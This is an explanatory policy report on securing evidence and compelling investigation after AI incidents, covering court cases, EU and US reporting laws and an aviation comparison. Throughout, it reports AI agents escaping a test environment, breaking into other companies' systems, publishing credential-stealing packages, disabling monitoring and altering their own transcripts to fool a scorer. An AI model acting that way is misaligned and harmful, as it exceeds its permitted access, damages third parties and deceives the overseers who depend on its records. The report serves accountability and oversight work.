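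*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui of the Washington Post, traces what happened to the crash data. The car uploaded the record to Tesla just after the crash, then marked its own copy for deletion once Tesla's system had confirmed receipt. A Tesla engineer testified that someone had probably deleted the central copy as well. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre and left with a thumb drive of data that the technician described as corrupted.

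In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected because starting the unit launches automatic processes, which can include software updates, and this could destroy the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for extracting the data. The hacker found the record in a forensic copy within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received it.

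Tesla then told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), the company explained that it normally finds such records by searching for the identifier of the car's Autopilot computer or of the trip. When a company says a record does not exist, an investigator should therefore ask which identifiers it searched for and where.

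Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered it to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and awarded $243 million against it. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla was still challenging it in November, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

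Even with the recovered record, the two sides disagreed about who was at fault. The record shows the car detecting a pedestrian about 116 feet away, a distance it would cover in 1.3 seconds at 62 miles an hour. The plaintiffs said the car should have warned the driver that the road was ending. Tesla said the same images proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

The plaintiffs found the data because the police had kept a machine with a second copy, but the client of an online financial assistant has no such machine. Even for cars, this method may no longer work, since the hacker says that Tesla has tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

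### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. They wanted to examine ChatGPT conversations for evidence that the model reproduced their articles. Most of those conversations belong to users outside the lawsuit, so the main objection was privacy, not trade secrecy.

The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million. It later offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that seemed relevant. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The judges thought that even conversations without copied articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. To protect users,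 they relied on the removal of these details, the limited size of the sample and a protective order.

AI incident investigators have good reason to insist on the same arrangement. When OpenAI selected its first transcripts for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, it searched for steps it already knew about and missed a large part of the agents' activity. A random sample avoids this problem and suits questions about patterns, such as how often an assistant recommends a fraudulent product, but it probably wouldn't include a single disputed conversation. A sample of 20 million conversations from a provider's 20 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any particular one.

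In May 2025 the court had also ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended for new conversations in September 2025. A party harmed by an AI system should ask for such an order early, because a court can't restore logs the provider has already erased.

### What the Daubert factors ask

After obtaining the records, a party still has to persuade the judge to admit its experts' conclusions. Federal courts in the United States apply the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* lists its five factors, which would raise these questions about a replay:

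| Factor | Question about the replay |
|---|---|
| Testability | Can another expert repeat it and possibly prove the conclusion wrong? |
| Peer review | Have other researchers examined the method and its software? |
| Error rate | How often does the method name a false cause or miss a real one? |
| Standards | Did the investigator follow rules set before the first run? |
| General acceptance | Do specialists in the field consider the method sound? |

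At the time of *Pickett*, New Jersey's criminal courts used the older *Frye* test, which depends only on whether a method is generally accepted. In 2023, the state's supreme court replaced it with a standard similar to *Daubert*, under which general acceptance can count in a method's favour but is not required. The *Pickett* court indicated that acceptance in one field may not be enough. DNA scientists could approve of TrueAllele's method while computer scientists doubted that the program implemented it correctly. A replay may similarly have to satisfy both machine-learning researchers and forensic examiners.

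Hashes and signatures should easily satisfy all five factors. Statistical tests of which model a service is running also have measured error rates, at least for the changes that researchers have tried. Replay is harder to defend because a judge will want to know how often the whole method reaches a wrong conclusion, and researchers have measured that mostly in simulations. AI judges that read only the transcript have a known but very high error rate.

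Sardianos and colleagues treat the error rate as a design goal and do not claim that meeting it would make evidence admissible. They note that the European Union leaves admissibility to national law.

A court may admit some of an expert's opinions and exclude others. When Tesla asked the judge in *Benavides* to exclude three of the plaintiffs' experts, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) examined the methods of one, the forensic engineer Alan Moore, separately for each alleged defect. Moore later testified at trial. An AI investigator should likewise separately report findings about the model's identity, the sequence of events and the cause, so that a weak causal finding does not discredit the others.

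### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to implement it in national law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, while earlier products remain under the 1985 rules.

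Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence at the defendant's disposal. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, taking into account trade secrets and third parties' interests. The court can impose measures to keep a secret confidential during and after the case. It can also require a party to present evidence in an easily understandable form, which could matter if a provider responds with millions of raw log entries. A defendant can request evidence from the claimant too.

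Under Article 10, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if the defendant fails to disclose evidence when the court orders it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

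If a European court had ordered disclosure in a case like *Benavides*, the manufacturer's failure to produce the data could have led to a presumption of defectiveness. The claimants would not have had to prove that the failure was deliberate. But Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has, so if a company never kept the logs, the claimant would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulties.

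The directive also leaves out many victims of AI incidents. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, and damage to property or to data that they don't use professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the defrauded clients of the advice firm probably could not claim under it. Hugging Face couldn't either, because it is a company.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have helped some of these victims by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and Sardianos and colleagues mention the withdrawal as one of the gaps in the law. Claimants outside the Product Liability Directive now depend on other national rules.

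### What a deployer can secure by contract

A deployer can avoid much of this litigation by agreeing on access to evidence before an incident. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that an investigation involving another company's model may depend on contractual rights to technical records and cooperation. It adds that existing contracts may not provide for adequate notice when the vendor substitutes a new model.

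The retention period should be longer than the deployer will probably take to notice a problem. Suppose the advice firm discovers the fraud after six weeks and its provider keeps requests for 30 days. The provider has already deleted the requests from the first 12 days, when the assistant's behaviour began to change. The contract should also let the firm stop all further deletion by giving notice of an incident, and should cover the seeds, settings and version records needed for a replay.

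The firm needs advance notice of model changes and an identifier, preferably a hash, for each version. It also needs the provider to keep the old version available for testing for an agreed period. Legal 500 advises companies to keep the vendor's notices and their own reviews of each change. Those documents would later show what the firm knew about an update and whether the firm tested it.

Many contracts require a provider to help after a data breach, but an AI agent can make an unauthorised transaction without causing a data breach. The duty to cooperate should also cover harmful or unauthorised actions. The contract should specify how quickly the provider must respond, which staff it will make available, who pays for replays, and which facts the provider may prove cryptographically instead of handing over the records.

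An audit right is of little use if the parties still have to negotiate the conditions of each inspection. In *Pickett*, the court postponed oral argument at least seven times while the lawyers tried and failed to agree on a protective order. A deployer and its provider can attach a complete protective order to their contract, naming a neutral expert, setting rules for taking notes and listing the tests the expert may run. They can also agree that if the provider loses or withholds a promised record, a court or arbitrator may assume the record would have supported the deployer. How far a court would enforce such a clause depends on national law.

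A small deployer may have to accept the provider's standard terms. It can still save its own copies of requests and responses, and check whether its insurance excludes losses caused by AI.

Clients harmed by the firm's assistant usually have no contract with the provider. The firm therefore needs permission to show the provider's records to clients, regulators and courts under suitable protection. Without it, a confidentiality clause may prevent the firm from using the evidence it has obtained.

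## Reporting laws and bodies with power to investigate

A contract binds only the companies that signed it, and a lawsuit often starts after the provider has deleted its logs. A public authority can act sooner, and on behalf of people who have no contract, if the law gives it the power. The law may allow it to receive incident reports, order a company to preserve evidence, demand records, or investigate on site. Most new AI laws deal mainly with incident reporting.

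| Law | Reports | Keeping evidence | Demanding records | Investigating on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Usually within 15 days | Logs for at least six months | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | No period in the Act itself | Yes | The Commission can test the model |
| California's SB 53 | Within 15 days | No duty | Under general state law | No special power |
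| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Within 72 hours | No duty | Mainly under general state law | Annual audit in Illinois |

### The European Union's two sets of rules

The AI Act's strictest evidence rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months, whereas Anthropic kept business customers' requests for about one month by default in 2025. Article 12 does not require hashes or published commitments, so a company could comply with a log it can rewrite.

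Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure has failed. The provider must also investigate the incident, though AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* notes that the Act prescribes no method. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. Under Article 26, a deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider first and the authorities afterwards, so a provider that may be at fault learns of the incident before the authorities do. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety law, can then demand documents and make unannounced inspections.

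These rules did not help with the incidents of 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law called the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for some systems. Even then, the duties would probably not apply to the financial advice firm, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and some insurance pricing but not investment advice.

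Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models fall under separate rules and must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains why it is uncertain whether this duty covered the Hugging Face intrusion. The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the intrusion, and "property" here seems to mean physical property. On that reading, the money the advice firm's clients lost would not count either.

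The Commission interprets the duty more broadly. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches, as does the voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Under the code, companies should also keep incident documentation for five years. Neither text binds a court. It is unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the attack. LawAI argues that GPT-5.6 Sol probably brought the incident within the Act, because OpenAI released that model to the public on July 9, after the incident began but before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. If so, the report had to cover every model that played a significant part.

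OpenAI notified the AI Office. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) objects that the EU does not require an independent investigation after such a report, or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. But the law allows an investigation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce Articles 91 and 92, which let it demand information from a provider and evaluate its model, with access to the source code if necessary. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

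The AI Office can act only on incidents it knows about. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this incident, and it has not said whether it reported the June breach of the Australian portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason.

### Why the intrusion fell below California's threshold

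When California's governor signed SB 53, Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems as examples of what companies would have to report. The statute is much narrower than that. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through its definition of a "critical safety incident", which New York and Illinois have copied. Three of the four categories require actual harm, from a single bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion, so only the remaining category could apply. Under that category, a model must have:

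- used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- done so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour; and
- shown by doing so that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The August investigation found that agents had altered some transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception, although they seem to have been trying to fool an automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff. The second condition was arguably met too, because ExploitGym tests hacking skill and nobody designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. The third is the hardest to satisfy, because the intrusion did limited financial damage and fell far short of mass injury.

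California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI. The definition requires a developer to judge the risk of catastrophe before reporting, although the report is supposed to give the state the information to make that judgment. LawAI would replace this test with a duty to report observable events, such as a model circumventing its controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not harm followed. LawAI would also extend the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it has not been publicly confirmed whether OpenAI's internal model exceeded that amount.

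The report on a qualifying incident can be very short. Under the statute's text, as published by Counsel Stack, the developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Later amendments are optional. The state's Office of Emergency Services can pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after considering any risk to trade secrets. The public can't obtain the report under the state's public records law and will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Any member of the public, including a harmed company such as Hugging Face, may also file a report, but the office doesn't have to review it.

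New York and Illinois will shorten the reporting deadline but add few other requirements. *The AI Enforcement Seesaw* (Hancock, 2026) says New York will set up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services and can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation because it requires companies to disclose information and leaves others to judge them.

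### Reports without a duty to keep evidence

LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the three state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. He notes that Illinois also requires an annual independent audit. An audit could reveal that a company keeps poor records, but it may take place months after an incident, when the company has already deleted the logs.

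A shorter reporting deadline only partly prevents the loss of records. If a provider deletes requests after 30 days and keeps doing so until it reports on the last permitted day, it will lose up to 15 days of records under California's rule and up to three under New York's. Requiring providers to stop deleting when they discover an incident would preserve all of these records, even while a provider was still deciding whether it had to report.

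GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. It would also extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and require independent investigation of the most serious incidents. Two of its other proposals directly concern disputes between companies. It proposes more reliable attribution of agents, which would have prevented Hugging Face's wrong guesses about who had attacked it. It also proposes a trial of safe harbours, which would give companies some protection from penalties if they report early and candidly.

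LawAI proposes that developers keep the evidence of an incident for five years. The proposal would let the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, examine the systems with outside experts and publish the findings. Developers would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting them by failing to look for them.

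A preservation rule still has to define which records belong to an incident. A company that saves only what it already knows to be relevant may miss much of the activity, as OpenAI did with its first set of transcripts. A rule that covered everything a system recorded over a stated period would avoid this, but it would require more storage and put more private data at risk.

California may adopt some of these ideas. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report came out in November, and its recommendations included a 48-hour reporting deadline and state licences for auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous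 OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. State officials might also assign auditors to companies, so that the auditors do not depend on the companies for work.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings. State officials could order a company to halt a model that posed an imminent threat of catastrophe, and the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after each order. That duty would not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI learned of a week after it ended. None of the recommendations is binding, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until December 7.

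### Federal requests and bills

In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that the force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. But Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30 that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

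NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices the same month, with a much lower threshold than SB 53. They define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company, so the Hugging Face intrusion would easily qualify. The agencies also offer a channel for reporting near misses and ask developers to find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

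The definition excludes events caused mainly by an adversary's instructions, such as a prompt injection. This distinction is sensible, but a company may not know the cause for weeks. A developer that wrongly blamed a planted instruction would misclassify the event. Companies should therefore report an event before classifying it.

Two bills would each create a federal investigative board. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes Senator Edward Markey's September proposal for an independent five-member board that could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on November 18, would instead place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*,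 this board could not regulate companies or enforce rules, its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, and a majority of its members would have to approve each investigation. The magazine mentions rules on access to information but no subpoena power. Without that power, the board would depend on companies' cooperation, as the outside investigators at OpenAI did.

Both proposals focus on major cyber incidents, so neither board would likely examine the advice firm's fraud or the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

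Other bills would only widen reporting. A post on the forum LessWrong, *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, describes the FRONTIER Act, which would give developers 72 hours to report incidents. Three of its four kinds of incident would be reportable even if they caused no harm. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* describes a bill that would use the Pentagon's purchasing power to make AI suppliers report acute risks to national security within 72 hours. It would cover suppliers with at least $100 million in defence contracts if they or the developers of their models also spend heavily enough on AI research.

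None of these bills had become law by the start of December, and any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats seem eager to use their majority. Markey has already promised many subpoenas. Congressional committees can demand records without a new law, but they choose what to investigate for political as well as technical reasons.

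### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used existing powers to serve OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sue the company on November 16. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents enter other companies' systems, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance. The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 for each violation. As of mid-November, the court had not ruled on either claim.

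Consumer and nuisance law may suit such a case better than the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. Fischer and Presta point out that the Act requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, which is hard to show when no person told the agents to break in. Bonta's office argues instead that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

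The complaint cites a figure that OpenAI gave Bonta's office: agents had escaped the company's control more than 80 times in tests. Reporting under SB 53 had not produced this information. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks, and it is unclear whether OpenAI volunteered the figure or gave it in response to the subpoena.

OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed and independent reports. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Hoefer warns that a company's openness can be used against it in this way. A candid report tells other developers what failed and when engineers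 knew about it, and a prosecutor or plaintiff wants the same facts.

### How air accident investigators deal with the same conflict

Air accident investigators also need help from companies that may be at fault. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered can take part, and they can bring the manufacturer's specialists as advisers.

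In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has all four powers. An airline must immediately notify the board of an accident and preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and related records until the board takes custody of them or releases them. The board can enter the site, inspect records and facilities, and issue subpoenas.

The board then invites the airline, the manufacturers and other organisations with relevant knowledge to join as parties. They supply technical staff and see the facts as the investigators collect them. They may not send lawyers or insurers' representatives, or release information without the board's permission. Each party can propose findings, but the board writes its own analysis, determines the probable cause and publishes its report. It may disclose a company's trade secrets only in limited circumstances, such as when public safety requires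 it.

Federal law bars the use of the board's report in a lawsuit for damages, so a manufacturer can help find the cause without giving the other side an official conclusion to use against it. This protection covers the board's conclusions. Victims can still use the underlying facts to hold the company liable, and courts generally admit investigators' factual reports.

If a similar body had investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI, Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal could all have been parties, and they would have checked one another's facts in private from the start. The investigators would have set the scope and could have asked why OpenAI's staff let the test run continue after the June 27 alert. The public would have read an analysis by investigators who did not depend on OpenAI to invite them to their next case.

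### Where the comparison with aviation fails

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI development with aviation, nuclear power and sensitive biological research as sectors where failures could threaten national security. Investigations can still differ between sectors with similar stakes.

An AI incident may be visible only in the logs of the company responsible, whereas a plane crash is obvious and leaves wreckage that the airline cannot secretly remove. Anthropic took about two months to notice that its model had sent the false tip to the police. A body that investigates AI incidents would therefore need a right to be notified of them, and companies would need a duty to detect them, like the one LawAI proposes.

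Regulators also prescribe what a flight recorder must capture and how well it must withstand a crash. AI companies have no standard recorder, and the agents in the Hugging Face case altered some of their own transcripts. Until such a standard exists, an investigator with full legal powers could still find that the records are of little use as evidence.

In aviation, the rule is that the country where an accident happens should lead the investigation, but this is hard to apply to software. When OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government portal, the harm was in Australia, but the transcripts belonged to OpenAI, an American company. Australian officials could have inspected the portal themselves, but would have needed help from OpenAI or the United States to get the transcripts. Article 78 of the AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries under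 suitable agreements, which would solve part of this problem.

An AI investigator would have to withhold some technical details, at least until the affected companies had made repairs, because a full account of how agents escaped a test environment might help an attacker or a future agent. Publishing the cause of a crash rarely helps anyone cause another.

In other respects, AI incidents are easier to investigate than air crashes. A provider that has kept the model and its inputs can rerun an episode hundreds of times, whereas a fatal flight cannot be repeated. A preservation order in aviation protects the wreckage, but an equivalent order for AI could protect a working copy of the system that caused the harm. The order should therefore forbid the provider to delete the model as well as the logs.

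### The case for and against a compulsory investigator

Companies now largely investigate themselves, and SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports the objection that this gives them too much control over cases where they have a conflict of interest. Their recent record supports the objection. Fischer and Presta say OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Australian breach before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI has apologised for how it handled the breach. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

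A voluntary system also penalises candour because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. An investigator with compulsory powers would treat both alike. It could also question the other companies involved, which investigators invited by a provider have no authority to do. In the Hugging Face case, the owner of the application on Modal has still made no public statement.

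Opponents can argue that the burden of these duties will outweigh their benefits. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, said SB 53 would make developers spend time and resources on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms. That argument was stronger in 2025, before agents had broken into other companies' systems. Reporting still takes time away from the response to an incident, because the engineers who can answer an investigator's questions are also containing the damage. Arnold and Llerena would ask for a simple notice at first and a full report once the event is over.

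A harder problem is that companies may look less carefully for incidents if every discovery can lead to an investigation. A duty to detect incidents helps only if someone can tell when a company neglects it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without outside verification, the authorities may enforce SB 53 only in egregious cases, and the same would probably be true of a duty to detect. Before anything goes wrong, regular audits could check whether a company's monitoring works. Protection from some penalties could encourage prompt reports, as it does for pilots who report their own mistakes, but it should not extend to companies that destroy records or conceal what they know.

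An investigator that collected several companies' secrets would also be an attractive target for thieves. It would rarely need to take the weights away, since it could order a replay on the provider's premises and watch. It may be harder to find people who can judge the replay. Arnold and Llerena doubt that states will often have the resources and expertise for cases involving national security, which favours a federal board. But a federal board inside an administration that opposes regulation might open few investigations, and under the ROOT CAUSE Act a majority of members could block any investigation. Markey's board would be more independent, although the president would appoint its members with Senate confirmation.

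On balance, the case for compelling companies to hand over evidence is strong for serious incidents that involve several companies, where no single company can supply the whole record or be trusted to select it. The case is weak for smaller failures, because a large developer may find dozens in a year of testing, and investigating them all would overwhelm any board. Developers should have to file a short report on each of these and keep the evidence, so that an investigator can go back to it if several failures later turn out to share a cause.
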